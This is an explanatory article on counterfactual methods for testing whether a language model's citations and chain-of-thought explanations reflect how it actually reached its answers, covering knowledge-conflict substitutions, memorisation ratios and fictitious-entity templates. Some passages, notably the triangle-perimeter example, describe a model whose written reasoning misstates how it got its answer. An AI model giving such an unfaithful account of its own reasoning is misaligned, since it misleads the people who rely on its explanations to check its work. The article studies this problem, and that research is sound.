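# Counterfactual tests of whether a language model's explanations match its computation

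## Faithful explanations and what an intervention can show

A large language model can explain its answer by citing a document, for example, or by writing out step-by-step reasoning that leads up to the answer (called "chain of thought"). Counterfactual tests check such explanations by changing one thing in the prompt or the reasoning, running the model again, and seeing whether the answer changes as the explanation implies it should.

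Even very simple cases need a counterfactual test. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a passage containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". It answers Berlin and cites the passage. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out that the model may have taken the answer from the passage, or it may have relied on facts memorised in training and then cited a passage that happened to agree. The output is identical and the citation is correct in both cases, so checking the citation against the passage cannot distinguish them. Wallat and colleagues therefore count a citation as faithful only if the passage supports the statement and also affected it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the belief that citations meet this condition a "critical, unverified assumption".

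Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. An explanation can have either property without the other. Human ratings measure only plausibility, since a person who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the more convincing word highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model decided.

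They also argue for asking how faithful an explanation is, and on which tasks, instead of treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation a person can read leaves out most of the computation, so a determined critic will always find an input where the explanation and the computation diverge. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, where a faithful explanation must identify the factors that mattered causally and relate them correctly, but need not report every internal operation. Much research assumes that written reasoning meets this standard. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and estimated that 21.7% rest a central claim on that assumption.

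### Two paths from prompt to answer

Write $X$ for the question and its context, $C$ for the written reasoning, $A$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the weights. The model draws the reasoning from the prompt, and then draws the answer from the prompt and the reasoning together:

$$C \sim p_\theta(C \mid X), \qquad A \sim p_\theta(A \mid X, C)$$

This gives a path through the reasoning, $X \to C \to A$, and a direct path, $X \to A$. The direct path exists because the model still has access to the prompt when it writes the answer, so information from the prompt need not pass through $C$, even though the model writes $C$ first. The weights $\theta$ affect every arrow and stay the same from run to run. Memorised knowledge is stored in $\theta$, so "answering from memory" means that $p_\theta$ returns the same answer to the question regardless of the passage. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026)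 uses a more detailed version of the same graph, in which each reasoning step depends on the query, the earlier steps, the weights and a noise term for random sampling.

Judea Pearl's work on causation supplies the quantities to measure. Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ an edited one, $C_x$ the reasoning the model writes from $x$, and $P(a \mid x, c)$ the probability of answer $a$ given prompt $x$ and reasoning $c$. Adapted from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, and averaged over samples of the reasoning, the effects are:

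$$\text{total} = P(a \mid x', C_{x'}) - P(a \mid x, C_x)$$

$$\text{direct} = P(a \mid x', C_x) - P(a \mid x, C_x)$$

$$\text{mediated} = P(a \mid x, C_{x'}) - P(a \mid x, C_x)$$

To measure the direct effect, an experimenter changes the prompt and keeps the old reasoning. To measure the mediated effect, the experimenter keeps the old prompt and swaps in the reasoning the model would have produced from the edited prompt. Pearl worried that quantities like these are hard to estimate in medicine, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Language models mostly avoid this problem, because an experimenter can rerun the same weights from the same starting point and paste in the reasoning each comparison needs.

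Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, did this with questions such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" The reasoning for that question is that one god rules the sea and the other fire, which points to no. If Neptune replaces Vulcan, the reasoning becomes that both are sea gods, which points to yes. They measured the mediated effect by keeping Vulcan in the question and supplying the Neptune reasoning, and the direct effect by asking about Neptune and supplying the Vulcan reasoning. They scored both effects as drops in accuracy. For GPT-4 on StrategyQA, the set of yes-or-no questions this one comes from, the mediated effect was 40.0 percentage points and the direct effect 22.2. On grade-school maths, GPT-4's direct effect was the larger, at about 30 points against 21. For ChatGPT on the same maths problems, the mediated effect was 56.3 points and the direct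 effect 1.0. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but they show that the balance between the two effects can shift with the task as well as the model. A small mediated effect is also weak evidence that a model ignores its own reasoning, because the model may well disregard a supplied paragraph about Neptune when the question is about Vulcan.

The direct and mediated effects don't have to add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. If the patient is given the drug but kept off aspirin, nothing happens, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the mediated effect is zero too. Yet the patient recovers under ordinary treatment, which includes both. A language model could behave the same way, adopting an altered fact only when the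 passage states it and the reasoning repeats it. Its answer would then stay the same in both mixed runs, where only the passage or only the reasoning is altered, but would change in an ordinary rerun on the altered passage.

### Three questions

There are three separate questions here. The first is whether changing the context $X$ changes the answer $A$. The second is whether changing the written reasoning $C$ changes $A$. The third is whether $C$ describes the process that produced $A$.

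A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning misrepresents how the model reached the answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. It works out the hypotenuse, 13 cm, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt, the model may write the same steps as before, copy 32 into the last one, and answer 32 without mentioning the line. Suppose the experimenter then changes that last step back to 30 and the model answers 30. This shows that the answer depends on the written reasoning, but the reasoning presented 32 as the result of an addition when the model had copied it from the prompt.

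Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, split faithfulness into three properties. Reasoning $C$ is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer $A$ ($H(A \mid C)$ is low), complete if the prompt $X$ adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known ($I(X; A \mid C) \approx 0$), and necessary if changing it changes the answer. They treat the properties as logically independent, and note that reasoning can be necessary while still omitting prompt information that mattered. The triangle example looks worse than that, because it seems to have all three properties. The line ending in 32 determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and editing the line changes the answer. But the text leaves out how the model got 32, and none of the three properties measures that earlier step from $X$ to $C$.

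Other papers draw related distinctions under different names. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) uses "explanatory" faithfulness for whether an explanation reflects the decision process, and "causal" faithfulness when the prediction must also depend on the generated reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) compares the earlier steps that affect a model's predictions with the earlier steps that the text presents as support. A model can rely heavily on its written reasoning and still use parts of it that the text doesn't present as support.

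The inference also fails in the other direction. Post-hoc reasoning is written after the answer is settled and does not determine it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for it by cutting reasoning short and inserting mistakes, but they observe that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. If a model retrieves "Berlin" from its weights and then writes "I remembered this", its explanation is correct even though it had no effect on the answer.

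### The basic experiment

Reading a transcript cannot establish that a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) points out that when a model fills in an intermediate structure before deciding, the decision can agree with the structure because the model used it or because a shortcut from the input led to the same decision. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this precise for small models that write chains of expressions $e_1, e_2, e_3$. A stepwise reasoner computes $e_3$ from $e_2$, while a skip-step reasoner computes it from $e_1$ and ignores $e_2$. Both produce identical text on a correct chain. Their outputs differ only when an experimenter replaces $e_2$ with something that does not follow from $e_1$.

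Most of these tests share the same basic experiment. An original run records the model's answer to the unaltered prompt. A counterfactual edit then changes only the thing under study, in the prompt or in the reasoning. A control edit changes something that should make no difference, such as swapping in a synonym or lightly paraphrasing, to measure how much editing alone affects the answer. The experimenter runs each version many times and compares how often each answer appears.

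The repetition matters because models usually pick their words partly at random. Suppose a passage gives a lake's mean January temperature as −6 °C, and a model asked whether the lake is usually frozen in January says yes 70% of the time. An experimenter changes −6 to 4, runs each version once, and sees the answer change from yes to no. Even if the edit had no effect, two single runs would disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

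A hundred runs of each version tell more (these counts are invented too):

| Version of the passage | "Yes" answers in 100 runs | Change from original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | |
| Control edit: "mean" becomes "average" | 66 | −4 |
| Counterfactual edit: −6 becomes 4 | 41 | −29 |

The standard error of a difference between two such rates is roughly 7 percentage points. The control edit's 4-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the counterfactual edit's 29-point difference is more than four standard errors from zero. With only ten runs of each version, the standard error would be about 21 points, and a fall from seven yeses to four would be weak evidence of an effect. Tests that involve written reasoning also need fresh samples of that reasoning, since it varies from run to run. Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 reasoning texts per question.

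The control edit hardly mattered in the invented case, but real control edits can affect answers as much as the edit under study. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender should have been irrelevant, and an 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence of each question, with a similar number of words changed, flipped 14.1% of the answers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of gender bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed slightly more answers after the gender swap (7.4%) than after the paraphrase (6.0%). Researchers can change a variable such as gender only by editing words, and every edit also makes incidental changes in wording.

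They also found that larger paraphrases can flip more answers, so the paraphrase control should change about as much text as the counterfactual edit. On one triage question, flips rose from 6% to 14% as harmless paraphrases went from changing 5% of the text to changing 60%. Repeated sampling is not a substitute for this control. In a separate set of medical cases, with ten samples per prompt, 14 of 24 comparisons exceeded sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 failed to beat the paraphrase control. The control can still detect large effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped gender and then asked whether the patient was male, the smaller of the two models they tested changed its answer 87% of the time, 84 points above the paraphrase rate. But the control can be too strict, because paraphrases sometimes shift the meaning, which can raise the paraphrase rate. A null result therefore means that the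 effect was indistinguishable from that of rewording, which does not rule out an effect.

Counting changed answers also ignores how much an edit changed the answers' probabilities. Siegel and colleagues point out that moving an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can change the model's top choice, while a much larger move, from 1% to 49%, can leave it the same. Always taking the most probable answer removes the randomness of sampling but not this problem, because a trivial edit can still change the top choice when two answers are nearly tied. Comparing the probabilities directly is better, and repeated sampling can approximate them if the model doesn't expose them.

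An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one, even with good controls. Suppose the experimenter edits the Berlin passage to name Hamburg. *Cited but Unused* (2026) proposes that if the model still says Berlin, the claim came from memory. Wallat and colleagues are more cautious. They allow that a model that did use the original passage might fall back on other evidence or its memory when the passage is altered. The unchanged answer shows that the model could give it without the passage's support. But if the passage and another source were both available from the start, this edit alone may not show whether the passage produced the answer in the original run.

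## Replacing the answer in a passage with another entity

Changing Berlin to Hamburg in a passage about Germany's capital creates a knowledge conflict, because the passage now contradicts a fact that the model memorised in training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated this kind of edit to measure how often question-answering models ignore the passage in their prompt.

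The test used two collections of questions, each paired with a passage that contains the answer. Natural Questions consists of real search queries, and NewsQA consists of questions about news stories. Software selected the questions whose answer was a named entity (a person, place, organisation, date or number) and replaced every mention of that answer in the passage with another entity. One question was whom the United States fought in the First World War. In the original passage, the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. The edited passage replaced Germany with Taiwan, and the model answered "Germany" for both.

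The edit has to replace every mention of the original answer, because the model could otherwise read it from a leftover "Germany". Longpre and colleagues counted only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited passage, so that they would not mistake an inability to answer the question for an effect of the edit. A correct answer doesn't show that the model had memorised the fact, though, because it could have read the answer in the passage. The researchers then sorted the answers to the edited passages into original (Germany), substitute (Taiwan) and other.

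### Four kinds of replacement

The choice of replacement determines what the test measures. Longpre and colleagues illustrate their four kinds with a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven:

| Replacement | "Saint Peter" becomes | What it isolates | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type | Mary Quant | Response to a contradiction when the new answer is still a person | 84% | 82% |
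| Different type | the United Nations | Response to an answer that makes no sense | 16% | not rated |
| By popularity | John Wayne | Whether the fame of the new entity matters | 98% | 87% |
| Alias | Simon Peter | Effect of new wording when the fact stays the same | 86% | 80% |
| None (unedited) | | | 98% | 91% |

The last two columns come from the researchers' own grading of 80 to 100 examples per row. "Fluent" means the new name fits the sentence grammatically, and "correct" means a person who read the passage picked out the intended answer. People missed the intended answer in 18% of the same-type edits and 9% of the unedited passages, so even a careful reader would not always answer with the substitute.

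Alias substitution, which replaces the answer with another name for the same entity, serves as a control. Simon Peter and Saint Peter are the same person, for example, so either name is correct, and any other answer reflects only the disruption caused by editing the passage. The model gave some other answer at least 15% of the time. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these cases and found that 40% were rewordings of the original answer that their exact-match scoring had rejected. In most of the remaining cases, the model picked an unrelated phrase from the passage or produced an answer found nowhere in it. Readers should therefore discount the results for contradictory edits somewhat, since editing alone can change the model's answer.

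Automatic replacement can still make a passage inconsistent. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a collection of about 99,000 substituted examples, swaps strings without tracking pronouns, so "he" can remain in a passage after a woman's name has replaced a man's.

### What the memorisation ratio leaves out

Longpre and colleagues summarise the outcome with the memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

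Here $p_o$ is the share of edited questions on which the model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share on which it gives the substitute. Other answers don't enter the formula.

Suppose two models each answer 100 edited questions. Model A gives the original answer 20 times and the substitute 80 times, so its ratio is 20/100, or 0.2. Model B gives the original answer 5 times, the substitute 20 times and something else 75 times, so its ratio is 5/25, also 0.2. The ratios are equal even though Model A usually follows the passage and Model B usually gives an answer that neither the passage nor the original fact supports.

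Real results can look a lot like Model B's. In one of the 2021 results on Natural Questions, 17% of the answers were the original and 47% were the substitute. The ratio is therefore 27%, and it leaves out the other 36% of the answers. The shares are also easy to mix up. The 47% is the share of answers that followed the document, but *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that the 2021 models ignored the document about 47% of the time.

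The "other" answers are also a mixture. In a sample of 40 from the same-type edits, Longpre and colleagues found that nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, given an edited passage in which "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated the phrase as "the oiled bird". Another 12.5% nearly matched the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", and 7.5% were rewordings of the original. Reporting the shares of original, substitute and "other" answers takes no extra work and avoids most of these problems.

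### Early results and the role of retrieval

In the 2021 experiments, Longpre and colleagues mainly used T5, a text generator from Google, which they trained to answer questions with one retrieved passage in the prompt. After training on Natural Questions, it rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. The memorisation ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had also occurred in training, and only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. The memorisation therefore seems to have come more from the question-answering training than from T5's earlier training on general text. Larger models kept the original more often, with the ratio on familiar answers rising from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

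Adding substituted passages equal to about a quarter of the original training set cut the ratio on familiar answers from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on unedited questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, but accuracy on the training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%.

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, traced the high ratios to poor retrieval during training. When they trained Fusion-in-Decoder, another model based on T5, on one retrieved passage per question, the passage contained the answer only 48.5% of the time. On the other questions, the model could answer correctly only from memory, so training rewarded it for relying on memory. Fusion-in-Decoder's developers had released a version trained on 100 passages per question, at least one of which contained the answer 88.7% of the time. Its memorisation ratio was 3.6%,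 against 14.1% for the model trained on one passage. The passages supplied in training mattered more than those supplied in the test, as a version trained on five passages had a ratio of 4.8% when tested on five and 4.2% when tested on one.

These ratios count only answers that matched the original or the substitute, so they can be low even when a model often doesn't follow the edited passages. With 50 passages, the model gave the original answer 1.1% of the time and the substitute 50.4%, for a ratio of 2.1%. Almost half of its answers were neither.

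Memorised knowledge also regained influence when the passages disagreed. Chen and colleagues edited a random half of the passages that contained the answer. On Natural Questions, the model then gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%, although the passages supported both equally. A test with a single passage, or with every passage edited, cannot detect this influence.

### Crude swaps and coherent passages

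Replacing the answer may itself make a model less likely to follow the passage. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which London replaces Washington D.C. in a sentence about the capital of the United States, but the sentence goes on to mention the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. The model may have been using the passage, since the rest of the sentence points to the old answer.

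Xie and colleagues avoided such leftovers by having ChatGPT write a new passage supporting the false answer. They also checked more carefully that the model had a memorised answer. Each model first answered the question without a passage and wrote supporting background. The researchers then showed it that background as evidence and discarded the question if the model changed its answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, when the only evidence was two coherent false passages, ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 3.7% and GPT-4's was 8.9%. When one passage was false and the other agreed with the model's memory, GPT-4's ratio was 65.4%. The researchers call this preference for evidence that agrees with the model's memory "confirmation bias".

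Coherence may only partly explain why the generated passages worked so well. A passage written to support a false answer tends to state it several times and give reasons for it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested repetition separately with false sentences such as "The capital of Poland is London". They used Pythia, a family of open research models, and checked whether each model gave London or Warsaw the higher probability. With one copy of the sentence, the false capital had the higher probability in 29% to 96% of prompts, depending on the model's size. With two copies, the range across sizes was 85% to 97%. Two identical sentences are no more coherent than one, so comparisons between swapped and generated passages should hold the number of mentions fixed.

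### Measurements on recent models

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open-weight models, from GPT-2 to the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the context more often. The median rise was 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57. Larger models still tended to keep memorised answers more often than smaller ones, as in 2021.

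The wording of the question could matter more than any of this. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised answer when the false sentence came before a plain question about the capital. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the same words for another country), the model gave the memorised answer 95% of the time. A memorisation ratio from a single question format therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will treat passages in general.

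They also asked for each fact with no false sentence present, a check the 2021 filter lacked. The smaller Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, could not name the author of any book in the test, so their low rate of memorised answers on those questions reflects missing knowledge rather than a preference for context.

Commercial models almost always follow a single false sentence. Jeripity Venkata put one before each of 450 PopQA questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. He included questions the models couldn't answer unaided, and the five models he tested had unaided accuracy of only 40% to 62%. Ignorance doesn't explain the whole result, however. In a version that also reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and Claude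 on 93%. Llama 4 Maverick followed it on 57% of the questions it had answered correctly and 83% of the rest.

The models followed the false sentence less often when the conversation included their earlier answer as their own previous turn. Claude then gave the false answer 85.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 84.0% and DeepSeek V3 53.4%. The drop was largest for well-known facts. Claude followed the false sentence on 95% of questions about obscure subjects and 72% of those about popular ones.

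Longer answers need a judge, often another language model, whose own memorised knowledge can affect its scores. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models wrote text from data about Czech and Slovak topics, some of it deliberately false. The false data lowered scores by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale when Kimi K3 was the judge, but the effect was three to four times larger with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. In an example from *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), a passage recommended motor oil for toothache. A model repeated the advice, as the task required, and GPT-4o marked the answer wrong because the advice was dangerous.

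### When the model gives the substitute

If a model answers Germany before the edit and Taiwan after it, its answer depends on the passage. Nothing else in the prompt could have suggested Taiwan, and the model is unlikely to have memorised it as the answer. At least for that prompt, this answers the first of the three questions, whether changing the context changes the answer. It doesn't show that the model needed the passage to answer Germany, since it might have given that answer without it.

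A low memorisation ratio does not show that the model used the meaning of the passage. A model could look for any country name near the words "declared war" and copy it. Longpre and colleagues also tested an extractive model, which can only answer with a span of text from the passage. Its memorisation ratio was close to zero because the original answer was no longer in the passage. A generative model that has learned to copy would score equally well, and training on substituted passages could teach a model to do this.

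One way to test for copying is to keep the entity and change what the sentence says about it. Chen and colleagues negated sentences containing the answer, for example changing passages to say that the Buffalo Bills did not win their division in 1995. When they negated every such sentence, Fusion-in-Decoder still gave the old answer 71% of the time with 100 passages. The model could have produced that answer from memory, because a negated sentence gives no alternative answer. But when a different entity replaced the old answer everywhere, the same model gave the old answer only 2.4% of the time. The two experiments used different subsets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but copying looks like the better explanation for most of the 71%.

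Fouilhé and colleagues removed this ambiguity by negating the false statement, as in "The capital of Poland is not London". Neither memory nor the passage now supports London as the answer, so a model that prefers it to Warsaw is probably just reacting to the word. The smallest Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, preferred the false capital in 96% of prompts before the negation and 97% after it. For the largest, with 12 billion, the figure fell from 51% to 9%. The small model's seemingly perfect response to context was almost entirely copying, while the large model's response mostly depended on what the sentence asserted. Any substitution test could easily include a negated version of each edited passage.

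Models also seem to be better at copying contradictory information than at using it. Sun and colleagues gave models passages that contradicted their memorised knowledge and asked them either to extract a sentence or to answer a question from the passage alone. The contradiction made little difference to extraction, but on the questions GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradictory passage than with one that agreed with its memorised knowledge.

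Copying is an awkward case for citations. If a model copies "1995" from a statement that the Bills did not win in 1995, the passage affected the answer but doesn't support it, so the citation fails Wallat and colleagues' test of faithfulness. The citation would pass if the model copied the date in the same way from the unedited passage.

### When the model keeps the original

If the answer doesn't change, the model may have answered from memory all along, or, as Wallat and colleagues acknowledge, it may have used the original passage and turned to memory only after the edit. The second could happen if the edited passage is hard to believe. The edit would then have caused the model to answer from memory, and the experimenter would be wrong to conclude that it had also done so with the original passage.

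There is good evidence that models keep their memorised answers more often when the replacement is implausible. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, T5's memorisation ratio on familiar questions was at least 83%, far above its ratio for same-type edits. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5.2 when they told it to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. When Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a model had kept its answer against a coherent false passage, they attributed 34 to ambiguous passages, questions of common sense, or questions whose wording suggested the answer.

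Whether a model is wrong to keep the original answer depends on its task. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) argues that a relevant passage should always take priority over memory, because facts change after training. That rule is reasonable for a company's own records but less so for web search, where sources often disagree. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) found that about 25% of unambiguous questions returned web results with conflicting answers. Annotators mostly chose the answer with the most support, but they also relied on the source's reputation and their own common sense. Common sense would lead a person to suspect a misprint in a passage saying that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917.

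An explicit instruction removes some of this uncertainty. Jeripity Venkata told models to answer only from the document, and all five gave the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but DeepSeek still gave it 71% of the time. A model that keeps the original answer when told to use only the document is at least failing to follow the instruction. But this doesn't show where the answer came from in the unedited run. Finding that out may require measurements from inside the network.

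It also helps to choose a more believable substitute, such as another plausible director for an obscure film. But the model has also memorised facts about other names in the passage, and any of these facts can contradict the edit. *MemoReason* (2026) found that accuracy fell as researchers replaced more of the entities in a document, then partly recovered once they had replaced most of them.

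## Replacing all familiar entities with fictitious ones

Replacing Germany with Taiwan in a passage about the First World War makes the passage contradict a fact the model learned in training, and also stops that fact from helping it answer. If the model then makes more mistakes, either change could be responsible. Inventing every name, date and number in the document removes the contradiction, because the model learned nothing about the invented entities in training. For the same reason, a correct answer almost certainly comes from the document. Comparing accuracy on the real and invented versions should therefore show how much familiarity helped, as long as the two versions are otherwise equally hard, which has been difficult to achieve.

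### Templates from mathematics problems

The method comes from tests of arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular public collection of grade-school maths problems that models may have seen in training. They turned each question into a template with slots for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions from each template. Conditions on the slots kept the problems valid, for example by ensuring that divisions gave whole numbers. The steps of the solution stay the same, so a model that follows them should do about as well on a new version as on the original.

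Most of the 25 models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 88.0% to 82.1%. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data, and hypothesised that the models were imitating reasoning steps from training instead of reasoning logically. But GPT-4o's score barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%), and o1-mini's rose from 93.0% to 94.5%.

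ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2024) replied that much of this could be due to chance or harder arithmetic. On 100 questions, the measured score of a model whose true accuracy is 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The new questions also used larger numbers. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original total was 62 toys, but the new totals ranged from 100 to 500. The post estimates that on this question the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three sums right from 86.6% to 82.1%. This 4.5-point fall is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though it comes from only one template. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same estimate fell only from 99.0% to 98.2%. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged that their results would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

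In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and used a regression that gave each of the 100 questions its own difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change. The numbers were larger across the whole dataset, and four of those eight changes were no longer significant after controlling for number size. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. The original claim therefore seems to hold for a few small models, all from 2024 or earlier. A non-significant result based on 100 original questions is also weak evidence that a model has no such weakness.

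Mirzadeh and colleagues reported much larger drops when they added an irrelevant clause to each problem, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1%. However, some of these clauses are ambiguous, and a sensible reader might take them into account when working out the answer. In a March 2026 repeat that kept only clauses that clearly didn't affect the answer, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 2 percentage points.

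### Matching the versions question by question

Longer documents about the real world are harder to turn into templates. In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite 300 Wikipedia passages with new names and facts, then write new questions about them. GPT-4 answered 53.1% of the two-step questions exactly right, compared with 69.9% on HotpotQA, an existing set of questions about real Wikipedia articles.

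These were different questions about different passages. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) argues that a difference in difficulty could explain the entire 16.8-point gap. The results in *CofCA* support this criticism. GPT-4 scored 57.3% on MuSiQue, 12.6 points below its HotpotQA score, even though the questions in both collections are about real articles.

Wu and colleagues also made a closer comparison, using original and rewritten versions of another 300 HotpotQA passages. GPT-4 scored 71.4% with the original passages and 65.6% after the names and other key terms had changed. Rewording the passages further by translating them into Chinese and back lowered the score another 2.1 points, to 63.5%. The total drop of 7.9 points was less than half the gap in the first comparison.

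### One template from MemoReason

Tighidet and colleagues avoided this problem by making every fictitious question a copy of a real one. They chose 100 documents, mostly introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, and wrote 12 questions about each. They generated ten fictitious versions of each document, which gave 1,200 real questions and 12,000 fictitious ones.

One of their examples is recognisably the history of France after the Second World War:

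| Slot in the template | Real version | Fictitious version |
|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Velanthor |
| Year of liberation | 1944 | 1938 |
| First new regime | Fourth Republic | Tessarine Commonwealth |
| War that ended it | Algerian War | Telvoran Conflict |
| Current regime | Fifth Republic | Sovereign Pact Stability Council |
| Year it was formed | 1958 | 1949 |
| Founder | Charles de Gaulle | Tarvien Molquesp |

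The question is how many years passed between the liberation and the formation of the current regime. The template stores the answer as a subtraction, so the answer is 14 in the real version and 11 in the fictitious one.

Rules keep each fictitious version consistent. Dates stay in their original order and near their original values, which keeps lifespans realistic. If a document reports 14 casualties, with 9 injured and 5 dead, a rule requires the total to equal the sum of the other two numbers. A fictitious version could then have 17 casualties, with 11 injured and 6 dead. A solver picks numbers that satisfy all the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the invented names and drafted the questions. The researchers checked that none of the names existed on Wikipedia or elsewhere on the web, and human reviewers had to correct almost half of the question-answer pairs.

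The question about Velanthor has a "variant" answer, which changes with the names and numbers. An "invariant" answer stays the same, as with the current regime, which is semi-presidential in both versions. "Refusal" questions ask for something the document doesn't contain, so the model should say it cannot determine the answer. Each document has one question of each class for each of four tasks: extracting a stated fact, arithmetic, reasoning about time, and other inferences.

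### How much accuracy fell

All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions of the questions with variant answers. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Arithmetic | Time | Other inference | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −1.4 (−9.2 to 6.5) | −15.6 (−23.2 to −7.8) | −7.4 (−14.6 to 0.0) | −9.3 (−13.6 to −4.8) |
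| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −4.0 (−12.9 to 4.6) | −3.7 (−11.5 to 4.1) | −15.7 (−24.8 to −6.5) | −6.0 (−12.0 to 0.1) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −4.8 (−9.3 to −0.5) | −4.8 (−9.3 to −0.6) | −11.3 (−18.2 to −4.5) | −7.0 (−12.0 to −2.6) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −4.7 (−9.4 to −0.2) | −7.4 (−11.3 to −4.0) | −11.8 (−18.8 to −4.9) | −7.8 (−12.5 to −3.7) |
| Gemma-4-26B | −6.9 (−13.2 to −0.7) | −4.6 (−10.3 to 1.0) | −8.1 (−15.1 to −1.4) | −4.2 (−7.7 to −1.4) |
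| Qwen3.5-27B | −5.3 (−10.2 to −0.8) | −4.4 (−9.2 to 0.0) | −10.0 (−17.7 to −2.5) | −5.0 (−9.0 to −1.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −6.5 (−11.8 to −1.5) | −2.6 (−8.3 to 2.9) | −10.4 (−16.1 to −5.0) | −5.4 (−10.3 to −0.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −3.0 (−9.5 to 3.6) | −4.1 (−9.7 to 1.4) | −12.6 (−19.1 to −6.4) | −1.9 (−6.2 to 2.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.2 (−12.4 to −2.1) | −6.7 (−10.8 to −3.1) | −9.6 (−15.1 to −4.6) | −3.1 (−7.3 to 0.8) |

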